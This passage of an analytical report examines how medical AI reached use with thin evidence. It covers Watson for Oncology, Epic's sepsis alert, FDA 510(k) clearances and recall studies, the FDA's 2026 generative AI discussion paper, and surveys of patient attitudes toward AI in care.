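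Before using Watson, Pusan ran a simulated test on existing medical data and spent more than six months training staff. But a Korean review, *Concepts, Characteristics, and Clinical Validation of IBM Watson for Oncology* (2017), concluded that nobody had yet fully validated the system's accuracy or medical efficacy. Two years after Gil began using Watson, its doctors published studies measuring their agreement with the system. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, reviewed the records of 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer, and Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019), in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, did the same for bowel cancer.

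Watson also had limits in daily use. A breast surgeon in Pusan told Korea Biomedical Review that a consultation with it took 20 to 30 minutes. Watson answered in English and did not account for Korean insurance rules, and the drug it ranked first could cost 10 million won (about $9,000 at the time). Chung said little had changed except that doctors had reaffirmed their own decisions. Doctors who follow their own judgment are unlikely to act on bad advice, so this probably limited the danger of early use, but it also limited the possible benefit.

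*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the health news outlet STAT published in Scientific American, found that only a few dozen hospitals had adopted the system. Doctors outside the United States complained that its advice favoured American patients and methods of care. Zhou and colleagues' 2021 review appeared more than four years after Gil began using Watson. It pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients, and it too examined agreement rather than survival.

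### The sepsis alert that came with the record software

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. It calculates a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Jercich described it in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* as part of Epic's electronic record, so a hospital that already used Epic did not need another supplier. Hundreds of hospitals began using it.

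Patients had little to do with adoption, since few would know that a sepsis score exists. The supplier and medical guidelines both encouraged it. An international campaign strongly recommends screening hospital patients for sepsis, and many hospitals responded by installing automated tools.

Epic's documentation gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63, which they published in 2021 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At a threshold of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis.

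For every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis and 181 had an alert. Of the alerts, 22 were correct and 159 were false. The model missed the other 44 patients with sepsis. An alert was right about 12% of the time, compared with a 6.6% chance of sepsis for a randomly chosen patient, so it gave only a little information.

A single accuracy score would hide most of this. The model was correct, whether or not it alerted, in about 797 of the 1,000 stays, while an alarm that never sounded would have been correct in 934.

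Many of the correct alerts may also have come too late to help. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 had not already received timely antibiotics, or about 5 in every 1,000 hospital stays. Staff would have had to respond to 38 flagged patients to reach one of these 183.

Epic disputed the study. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reported the company's objection that the researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. A higher threshold would have cut false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases, and the AUC does not depend on any one threshold. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Deaths are the right outcome to measure, but the association could reflect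 other improvements in care at the same time.

Part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called these codes imprecise but accepted that Epic had not made an error in its analysis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects infection already, so the model could score well by detecting that suspicion. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's success in identifying high-risk patients was 87%, but fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

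Later tests of the first version confirmed that its performance was poor and varied by hospital. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients and calculated an AUC of 0.65. The 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, was entirely below Epic's range. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals and was lowest at the two where sepsis was most common.

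Epic released a second version in 2022. It is trained on each hospital's own past patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, which addresses two of the criticisms. The best test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), whose team included some of the Michigan researchers. Across 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, the new version had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients.

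Performance improved, but false alarms remained common. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The table gives their figures for two sites, and the 2021 figures, as approximate numbers per 1,000 patient visits.

| Per 1,000 visits | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 2, Michigan, 2024–25 | Version 2, MetroHealth (Cleveland), 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
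| Patients with sepsis | 66 | 41 | 18 |
| Correct alerts | 22 | 25 | 11 |
| Missed cases | 44 | 16 | 7 |
| False alarms | 159 | 165 | 43 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 12% | 13% | 20% |

The Michigan columns are only roughly comparable, because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the later one included emergency patients. As Epic advises, Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. This removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases were counted as missed, the share caught there would fall from 60% to about 42%.

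Results also depend on whether researchers judge accuracy for a whole stay or for each score. A patient may receive dozens of scores, and an alert on the first day counts as correct for the stay even if sepsis develops a week later. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version had an AUC of 0.86 for whole stays and 0.62 for individual scores. Judged by individual scores, it gave about 24 false alerts for every true one.

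By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues noted that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. The researchers collected their own data after the new version had gone live. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, the most cautious kind of test, but this was impractical because their hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. Their study did not measure whether the alerts reduced deaths.

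### Patients, payment and the supplier

| | Computer-aided detection | Watson for Oncology | Epic sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main driver | Extra insurance payment | Competition for patients, at least in Pusan | Supplier, helped by guidelines |
| Evidence when use began | Mostly tests on stored mammograms | Mostly agreement with doctors | Supplier's tests at three sites |
| First large independent test | 2007, nine years after approval | No trial of outcomes among the studies above | 2021, three years after release |
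| What followed | Use kept growing | Few hospitals adopted it | Supplier released a better version |

The product most clearly aimed at attracting patients spread the least. Computer-aided detection was used on most US screening mammograms, and Epic's alert reached hundreds of hospitals, without patients having to ask for either. Hospitals can therefore deploy AI prematurely without demand from patients, and the products that spread through payment and bundling reached far more people than the one aimed at attracting patients.

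Demand did drive computer-aided detection if Medicare's fee counts as demand from a customer. But Medicare paid because Congress required it to, after manufacturers lobbied, and clinics received the fee for using the software whether or not it found more cancers.

All three cases are well known partly because later results disappointed, and researchers have less reason to write about an early purchase that worked. These cases can show how premature deployment happens, but not how often. The Watson case provides no evidence for the fourth link in the claim, that the institution would have tested for longer without the demand, because nobody recorded how long Pusan would have waited if its patients had stayed local.

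## FDA clearances and recalls of AI devices, 1995 to 2026

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices is less selective evidence than the three hospital systems, because it includes the devices the agency has identified as using AI, whether they turned out well or badly. The agency also publishes records of recalls, which are corrections or removals of marketed devices because of a fault or a breach of the rules.

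The FDA's list shows only which AI devices companies may sell. A hospital might never buy a cleared device, or might test it for a year before using it. The FDA's records are therefore of little use for studying hospitals, but they can be used to check whether suppliers tested less where demand was stronger.

### How a device reaches the market without a trial

The 510(k) route takes its name from a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Take an invented program that measures lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer, on CT scans. Its maker goes through four steps:

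1. It picks a predicate, meaning a device already legally on sale in the United States, such as an older program that measures nodules.
2. It shows that the new program has the same intended use as the predicate.
3. It compares the technology. If the new program uses a neural network and the predicate used hand-written rules, the maker must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the program is as safe and effective as the predicate.
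4. The FDA decides whether the two are substantially equivalent. If they are, the maker can start selling.

A device that fails the last step, or has no predicate, needs De Novo review or premarket approval. De Novo review is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device, and the maker has to show directly that the device is safe and effective. Premarket approval is for devices that could cause serious injury, and it requires clinical evidence. Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had let onto the market by July 2023, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo review and three through premarket approval.

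None of the four steps requires the maker to find out whether patients do better. A small test on stored scans can be enough. Among the 691 devices, the median sample was 300 people when the maker reported a number. The predicate may not have had a trial either, so, as Abulibdeh and colleagues point out, a gap in the evidence can pass from one generation of products to the next. About a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from predicates that did not use AI.

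The maker must also supply either a public summary or a promise to release its safety evidence on request. Under federal rules, the summary names the predicate, describes the new device and its intended use, and compares the two devices' technology. It must describe clinical tests only if the maker relied on them to show equivalence. If a summary mentions no clinical study, the maker may have run none or may have run one it did not need to cite.

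A missing trial is therefore weak evidence of haste. Drug companies also face impatient patients and investors, but they still run trials because they cannot sell a new drug without them. Most device makers have no such obligation, though they can do more testing than 510(k) requires. If demand shortens testing, then among devices that went through the same route, those whose makers faced more pressure should have less evidence behind them.

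### The list passes 1,500

The earliest device on the list dates from September 1995. The FDA cleared 437 of the 691 devices before 2021 and the other 254 over about the next two and a half years. The list held 950 devices by August 2024 and 1,017 by February 2025. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (Lee, Jay and colleagues, 2026) started from the February 2025 list. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 1,357 devices on 5 December 2025. In September 2026 the trade outlet MedTech Dive reported a US health department figure of more than 1,500.

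This growth shows that suppliers expected to sell AI, though probably not to patients. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 devices (78%), and hospitals and imaging clinics buy that software.

### What the audits counted

Estimates of the share of these devices that have been studied range from 0.2% to 56%, mostly because research teams differed in what they counted as a study.

A 2021 audit found few prospective studies supporting the AI devices authorised up to then. In 2024, researchers looked for clinical validation data on 521 authorised devices and found none for 226. In 2025, another team reported that 55.9% of 903 devices had a clinical performance study.

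Researchers read the FDA's summaries for the 691 devices and found that the summaries for 323, or 46.7%, gave no study design. Makers reported prospective data for 53 devices and a randomised trial for six. Three summaries included results for patients, such as vital signs or survival.

Abulibdeh and colleagues applied the strictest test, searching ClinicalTrials.gov, the public register, for the trial registration numbers listed in the FDA's summary pages. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Of those 34, twelve had posted results and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, while 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar stand-in and three measured things such as workflow.

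| Devices | Evidence that researchers looked for | Share of devices that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 903 | A clinical performance study of any kind | 55.9% |
| 521 | Clinical validation data | 56.6% |
| 691 | Prospective data in the FDA summary | 7.7% |
| 1,357 | A link to a registered trial | 2.5% |
| 1,357 | A registered trial with a patient-centred main outcome | 0.2% |

These figures are compatible. If the maker of the nodule program tested it on 300 stored scans and described the test in its summary, the program would have a clinical performance study and count in the first row. It would not count in the last three rows, because it would have no prospective data, registered trial or patient outcomes.

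The lowest figures probably understate the evidence. A clearance summary cannot list the registration number of a trial that began after clearance, and Abulibdeh and colleagues did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They also acknowledge that manufacturers may hold undisclosed test results. However, the 2.5% figure is slightly too high, because they describe all 34 trials as prospective but list four as retrospective in their own breakdown. Excluding those four leaves 30 trials, or 2.2% of devices.

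The 0.2% figure does not measure premature deployment, because lower-risk products may not need an outcome trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort all the devices by risk or by how closely a doctor supervises them, so their count cannot show how many of the other 1,354 had too little evidence for their use.

Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of non-AI devices and say that the gaps they found may not be unique to AI. An ordinary infusion pump or surgical clip can also go through 510(k) without a trial. If the evidence for those products is equally thin, the 510(k) rule explains most of the gaps, and excitement about AI explains little.

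### Whether testing got thinner as AI boomed

Orthopaedic AI devices became more likely to be clinically tested as enthusiasm for AI grew, the opposite of what we would expect if demand shortened testing. Lee, Jay and colleagues examined 70 of these devices, most of them programs that help surgeons plan operations or spot fractures on X-rays. The FDA cleared an average of three a year from 2017 to 2019 and 16.6 a year from 2022 to 2024. Over the same period, the share without any clinical testing fell from 62.2% to less than 20%. Six of the 70 devices had a formal prospective trial, and the FDA cleared four of those six in 2024.

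The early figure covers only about nine devices, so two or three more tested products would have changed it a lot. Most of the improvement came from studies on stored data, which support 68.6% of the 70 devices. Makers may also test more because reviewers ask for it, regardless of customer demand. Even so, testing did not decline as clearances rose fivefold.

Among the 691 devices, those cleared from 2021 onwards were more likely than older ones to have efficacy data in the summary (35.8% against 23.8%) and some assessment of bias (19.3% against 2.5%). But they were less likely to have a published safety assessment (13.4% against 36.8%) or a peer-reviewed paper (31.9% against 43.7%). There has been less time to publish papers on newer devices, but that cannot explain the fall in safety assessments, which makers complete before clearance.

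Differences between medical specialties also hint that pressure from patients is not the main cause of thin evidence. If it were, trials should be rarest for products that patients know and ask for. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for 0.3% of radiology devices and none of the 22 anaesthesia devices, against 9.5% in cardiology and 9.7% in neurology. Yet radiology and anaesthesia software is among the medical AI that patients are least likely to see. Precedent explains the pattern better, since radiology has hundreds of cleared programs that can serve as predicates. This is only a hint, because the numbers of trials are small (three in radiology) and nobody measured demand in any of these fields.

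### Recalls and companies with shareholders

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, August 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of investor pressure. The researchers matched the 950 devices on the list to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They sorted each device by the validation reported in its FDA summary (none, a test on stored data or a prospective trial) and used financial databases to check whether its maker was publicly traded.

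Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 devices, or 6.3%. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one recall event, which gave 182 events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of them, and lost or delayed functions caused 44. At the end of the study, 108 events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues put at roughly twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. Part of that difference may come from the age of the products, because the FDA had cleared many of the AI devices only recently and later recalls had not had time to happen. For example, if makers recall two in every 100 devices each year, however old the devices are, then 100 devices on sale for five years have ten recalls, two of them (20%) in the first year. Adding 100 devices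 that went on sale a year ago raises the first-year share to four of twelve recalls (33%), though no device has become riskier.

Lee and colleagues also calculated the share of devices still free of recalls at each age, using a method that allows for some devices' short follow-up. The share was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, then roughly 1.5% a year for two years and less than 1% a year after that. Recalls therefore do concentrate in the early years, as one would expect if clearance let through faults that a longer test might have caught.

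They then estimated, in a single model, how the odds of a recall varied with validation, type of company, medical specialty and whether clearance came before or after the start of 2020. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from listed companies had 5.9 times the odds of devices from private companies (2.4 to 14.6). If 2% of private companies' devices had a recall, that would mean about 11% of listed companies' devices did.

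The gap is wider in the raw totals. Listed companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of recall events and 98.7% of recalled units. They had about one recall event for every three devices, compared with about one for every 30 at other companies.

Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch faster, and call for further study. They had no data on investors, launch dates or the length of any test. Comparing listed with private companies is also a poor way to measure investor pressure, because private companies have investors too. A start-up that needs clearance to raise its next round of funding may be in more of a hurry than a listed manufacturer that has been selling products for a century.

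### Other reasons why listed companies recall more

A fault is more likely to be reported when more units of a device are sold. If each hospital that uses a device has a one in 1,000 chance each year of noticing and reporting a hidden fault, the chance that at least one hospital reports it within the year is about 1% with ten hospitals and about 63% with 1,000. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for sales, and almost all of the nearly 1.8 million recalled units came from listed companies.

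The range of products also differs. The FDA's list includes both stand-alone programs and whole scanners with an AI feature, and large manufacturers sell most of the scanners. Makers have recalled "AI devices" because of a low battery, a cracked probe handle, lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, and a scanner loud enough to threaten patients' hearing. None of these faults involved an algorithm, so a trial of the algorithm would not have found them. In Lee and colleagues' count, physical and biochemical hazards caused 27 of the 182 events. A big manufacturer may sell several related models, and because each model counts as a separate event, one software fault can add five or six events to the company's total.

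Companies also differ in how they report faults. A recall means that a company noticed a problem and dealt with it formally. A listed manufacturer has staff who file recalls, and it risks trouble with its shareholders if it hides a problem. A start-up may fix the same fault overnight with a software update. Lee and colleagues left out updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so a low recall count may partly reflect faults fixed without a recall.

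Among recalled products, 40% of those from private companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 77.7% of those from established listed companies and 96.9% of those from smaller listed ones. These figures cover only recalled products, so they don't show how often listed companies test the rest.

Lee, Jay and colleagues found an exception in orthopaedics. About 23% of the 70 orthopaedic devices had no clinical testing, yet none of the 70 had a recall or an adverse event report. At the overall recall rate of 6.3%, four or five recalls would be expected. Private companies made 44 of the devices and most of the 70 were new to the market, so they had probably sold little and not been on sale for long. Untested devices can go years without a recall if few people use them, or if nobody can tell when they are wrong.

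The possibility that faults go unnoticed limits every study of recalls. A cracked handle is obvious, but a tumour that a program failed to mark may be found two years later, when nobody connects it to the software. The FDA's database of adverse events held 489 reports on 36 of the 691 devices. Of these reports, 458 concerned malfunctions, 30 injuries and one a death. Reporting is patchy, and the database was poorly designed to catch missed diagnoses.

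### A second study finds a weaker link

A study published in 2026 followed 903 AI devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, and half of those recalls came within 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published studies. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52. (A credible interval is the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, if the model and its starting assumptions are right.)

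That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The data are compatible with a recall rate anywhere from 16% lower to 3.5 times as high for devices with missing information. The researchers concluded that missing information was associated with more recalls, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

| | Lee and colleagues | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
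| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Comparison | No validation reported, against some | Missing information on clinical studies, against published studies |
| Result | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) |

The two results are compatible, since their intervals overlap between 1.6 and 3.5 and a doubling of risk would fit both. The 2026 study also used a cautious statistical method, which assumes that most factors have little effect unless the data strongly show otherwise. With 43 recalled devices, they seldom did. The study's largest estimate (4.28, with an interval from 1.01 to 13.10) was for devices already flagged by a tool that tracks safety reports after launch, so it reflects how companies and regulators detect faults more than it reflects testing before launch.

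Both teams started from nearly the same list in the same year, but one found 17 more recalled devices than the other. Lee, Jay and colleagues reported recalls for nearly 10% of AI devices, while the researchers who audited 691 devices reported 5.8%. The audit's researchers added that this was lower than the recall rates for non-AI devices such as surgical equipment and implants. That comparison favours AI less than it seems to, because software mostly fails by giving a wrong answer that someone has to notice, whereas an implant can break inside a patient.

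Based on the recall studies, devices without reported validation probably cause somewhat more trouble after launch. The studies provide very little evidence that investors are the reason.

### Generative AI and the August 2026 discussion paper

Generative AI fits poorly into the 510(k) system because a product that can produce endless different answers is hard to compare with a predicate. In September 2026 a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. The audit of the 691 devices had found two, so the count depends on the definition. Generative AI was already common in hospitals, but mostly in tools such as ambient scribes, which companies sell without FDA clearance. Some wellness features sold to the public also fall outside the agency's review.

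On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for advice in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It stressed that the paper was neither draft guidance nor a change of policy. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, the regulatory specialist Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions for the public in the FDA's paper.

The FDA suggests rating each product on how independently it acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong answer would be. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. A tool that explains what a blood test measures would rate low on both scales, and one that changes insulin doses by itself would rate high on both. Riskier products would need more evidence.

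The FDA described its approach to testing before sale as loosely inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials, according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. The maker would first run the product through benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour, and then confirm the results in conditions closer to care. Lenz lists the options as tests on past patients' data, "shadow deployment" (a silent trial), actors playing patients, review by clinicians and prospective studies. Only a prospective study that measured outcomes could reach the highest grade of validation.

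Many companies build products on models that other firms own and do not fully explain. Under the FDA's approach to this problem, a model's owner could choose to submit a confidential file so that reviewers could learn about the model underlying a product. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to prove its product safe and effective.

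The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Gans's case for learning through use is similar, and both depend on somebody monitoring the product and being able to stop its use. Lenz, who works with device makers on FDA matters, says the agency has offered this exchange before in other guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the focus on monitoring. She also said that hospitals are unsure who should check whether a product still works, and that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

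The FDA has not said which generative AI functions count as medical devices, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Until it does, companies have a reason to build products that clearly fall outside the definition. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device firms, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools now on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that many companies will wait for clarity because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". The unclear rules steer suppliers towards products that need no evidence before sale, regardless of demand for AI.

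### What the comments asked for

RAPS's *GenAI* reported more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice. According to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026), provider groups wanted the makers of these devices to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that makers are best placed to evaluate them. That would relieve hospitals of a duty many cannot carry out, but it could also give them less reason to evaluate the devices locally.

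*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, January 2025) reported that AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby group, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient. The American College of Radiology, whose members use most of the cleared AI devices, wanted the agency to update its routes for bringing devices to market.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and the owners of large AI models, made the business case against strict rules in a letter of 19 October 2026. It warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and let other countries take the lead in medical AI. The Chamber applied this warning to errors "in either direction", so it was not simply arguing for fewer rules.

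Some of its objections are specific enough to test. It wanted objective criteria, with worked examples, for placing a product on the two scales, because reviewers might otherwise treat similar products differently. It also feared that sharp boundaries between categories, where a small change in wording could bring much heavier requirements, would lead companies to design around the boundaries instead of reducing the risk. It asked the FDA to count errors in both directions, since a chatbot can do harm by sending healthy people to an emergency department or by telling a sick person to stay at home.

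The Chamber also opposed treating a product as riskier merely because patients use it directly. It considered a tool that gathers information for a later appointment much safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. The distinction is fair, and the FDA's second scale could accommodate it. But a patient at home has no clinician to catch a mistake, which is a good reason to ask for more evidence when a tool's answer could lead the patient to act before an appointment.

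The argument about delay is hard to apply to AI devices because almost nobody has measured how much they help patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues found outcome trials for only three devices, so regulators have little evidence for comparing the harm of delay with the harm of an untested launch. Some of the other devices may save lives, and delaying those would be a serious loss, but we can't tell from the existing evidence which ones they are.

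The FDA cited patients' interests in explaining why it had to act. Its press release (FDA, 2026) tied the paper to the Trump administration's aim of using AI to bring medical products to market faster, and the director of its device centre said that patients and clinicians deserve regulation that "keeps pace" with innovation. But when the FDA consulted separately on how AI devices perform in everyday use, patients who wrote in called for stronger reporting after launch, while device companies opposed new requirements, MedTech Dive reported. People who write to regulators are not typical patients. Still, whereas AIDS activists pressed the FDA to approve drugs faster in the 1980s, the pressure for speed on AI devices has come mainly from government and industry.

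A silent trial can produce evidence within weeks where cases are common, so testing and access need not always conflict. The Chamber asked the FDA to publish examples of when such a trial would be enough to support a decision. If the agency did so, makers would know in advance what a faster route to market required.

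## What patients say about AI in their care and what they pay for, 2018 to 2026

The FDA's list is weak evidence of what patients want, and studies that asked people directly seem to contradict each other. In an American experiment, people were much less willing to see a doctor who used AI, but in a survey across 43 countries, most hospital patients preferred hospitals that used it. Much of the gap is probably because the two studies described different kinds of AI and offered people different choices.

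### A doctor who uses ChatGPT

Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, asked 1,762 US adults to imagine that they had moderate symptoms and were thinking of seeing "Doctor M", who had average experience and expertise. The researchers randomly varied what the description revealed about AI and kept the rest the same. Participants rated how likely they were to seek help from Doctor M on a five-point scale, which Chen and Cui converted to run from 0 to 1, so one point on the original scale equals 0.25.

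| What participants read about Doctor M | Participants | Average intention to seek help |
|---|---|---|
| Does not use AI at all | 435 | 0.63 |
| Nothing about AI | 421 | 0.50 |
| Uses AI to a moderate extent | 481 | 0.34 |
| Uses AI extensively | 425 | 0.30 |

Saying that the doctor used AI moderately lowered the doctor's score by about two-thirds of a point compared with saying nothing about AI, while saying that the doctor did not use it raised the score by about half a point. Extensive use lowered the score only slightly more than moderate use, so most of the drop came from mentioning AI use at all. Trust in the doctor, both as a person and as a professional, also fell. Chen and Cui had expected Republicans to be warier, but the aversion was similar across parties, ages, genders and levels of education. A clinic relying on these figures would have reason to advertise that its doctors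 avoid AI.

The description gave ChatGPT as its example of AI, and the experiment ran from 17 to 20 June 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Chen and Cui point out that patients may doubt the judgment of a doctor who relies on a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT. These patients might still welcome software made to find tumours on scans. Participants were also not told whether AI made Doctor M more accurate. Because only the information about AI differed between the four versions, it probably influenced participants' answers more than it would influence a patient who is also comparing distance, insurance and a friend's recommendation.

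The aversion was weaker among people who used AI often and somewhat stronger among those who rated their own knowledge of AI highly, though the second result could easily be due to chance (P = 0.08). If using AI reduces the aversion, patients have probably become more open to it since 2024, because far more people now consult chatbots about their own health.

### Patients who prefer a hospital with AI

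The best evidence that patients want AI comes from *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025). Between February and November 2023, 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals filled in a questionnaire, and 71.4% said they would prefer to visit facilities that use AI software.

The 71.4% probably overstates how much patients wanted AI. The question offered four answers, none of them neutral, so patients without an opinion had to pick a side or skip the question. Most of the 71.4% chose the milder answer, and only 15.2% of patients said they would always prefer a facility with AI. When a similar question allowed a neutral answer, 62.0% had a positive view of facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis and 28.4% were neutral. Staff handed out the questionnaires or left them in waiting rooms, about half of them in radiology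 departments, so the patients who answered may have been unusually interested in technology.

Busch and colleagues suggest that patients may see AI as a sign that the whole hospital is modern. They did not test this, but it fits the economists' argument that hospitals use equipment to signal quality when patients cannot judge results. A patient who reasons this way wants a good hospital and would presumably be just as happy with other evidence of quality.

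Patients who described their health as very poor were the least keen on AI in medicine. Of these 199 patients, 55.8% had a negative view, compared with 6.6% of those in very good health. Busch and colleagues suggest that depression or past bad experiences of care might partly explain this. A hospital that goes by the average patient's opinion could misjudge the views of the people who use it most.

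### A doctor first, with AI as a helper

When asked to suppose that AI was about as accurate as doctors, 72.9% of patients in that survey wanted a doctor and AI to make the diagnosis together, with the doctor making the final decision. Only 6.6% wanted the doctor alone, and 4.4% wanted AI alone.

Research on cancer patients has produced similar findings. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies published from 2019 onwards, covering 2,114 patients. In the nine studies that asked about preferences, most patients wanted a doctor who used AI as an aid. In one study of skin cancer screening, 83.4% preferred this to a doctor alone or AI alone. Patients in Asia were more accepting than those in Europe and North America. Only 6.5% of the patients were North American, so the review is weak evidence of American opinion.

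A more recent American survey found much less enthusiasm. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 US adults in November 2025 whom they would trust most with a complex diagnosis. Most (62.8%) chose a doctor relying on expertise alone, 26.7% chose a doctor who diagnosed first and then used AI to confirm, and 7.8% chose AI first with a doctor checking. The sample came from a commercial online panel, was about two-thirds male and had few people under 30, so the exact percentages may not hold for the country.

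Patients can also trust a hospital's AI and still prefer a person. Wen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When trust does not translate into service preference*, surveyed 214 patients who had used a Chinese hospital's service built on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The service recommended which department to visit, explained test reports and suggested treatments. While 46.7% trusted it and 13.6% distrusted it, 67.8% still preferred the traditional human service. The hospital had launched the AI service in February 2025, three months before the survey began.

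| Study | What people chose between | Human only | Human and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busch and colleagues, 43 countries, 2023 | Ways to reach a diagnosis, if AI is as accurate as doctors | 6.6% | 72.9%, with the doctor deciding |
| Kirchberger, United States, 2025 | Most trusted way to reach a complex diagnosis | 62.8% | 26.7%, with the doctor going first |
| Wen and colleagues, one Chinese hospital, 2025 | Preferred type of hospital service | 67.8% | About 26% |

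The studies differ in country, year and type of respondent, so no single cause can explain the gap between 6.6% and 62.8%. But unlike Kirchberger, Busch and colleagues told patients to assume that the AI was as accurate as a doctor, which is what validation is supposed to establish. If this assumption accounts for much of the gap, patients want AI that has been shown to work, and a hospital that deploys an untested tool is not giving them what they asked for.

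How the doctor uses AI also affects patients' trust. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany in which people imagined being the patient at four eye appointments. In some appointments the doctor worked without AI. In others, AI highlighted features on images of the retina, and in some of these it also suggested a diagnosis for the doctor to review.

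In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust in the medical decisions was 5.28 out of 7 without AI and 5.37 when AI only highlighted features, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust fell to 5.00 when AI suggested a diagnosis, but people were not significantly less willing to follow the doctor's advice.

The second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. A suggested diagnosis lowered trust if the doctor saw it alongside the images, but not if the doctor had already reached an independent view. People feared that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, and several wrote that the doctor should record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The participants were mostly students and were about 25 years old on average, so the results may not carry over to older patients, who have more eye disease.

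These drops in trust are much smaller than the one Chen and Cui found. An eye clinic's image software is more specific, and perhaps more reassuring, than a doctor consulting ChatGPT. Some participants also barely noticed the AI. In the first experiment, Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 95 of 625 respondents for failing to correctly identify how the doctor had used it.

### Openness falls, and patients ask to be told

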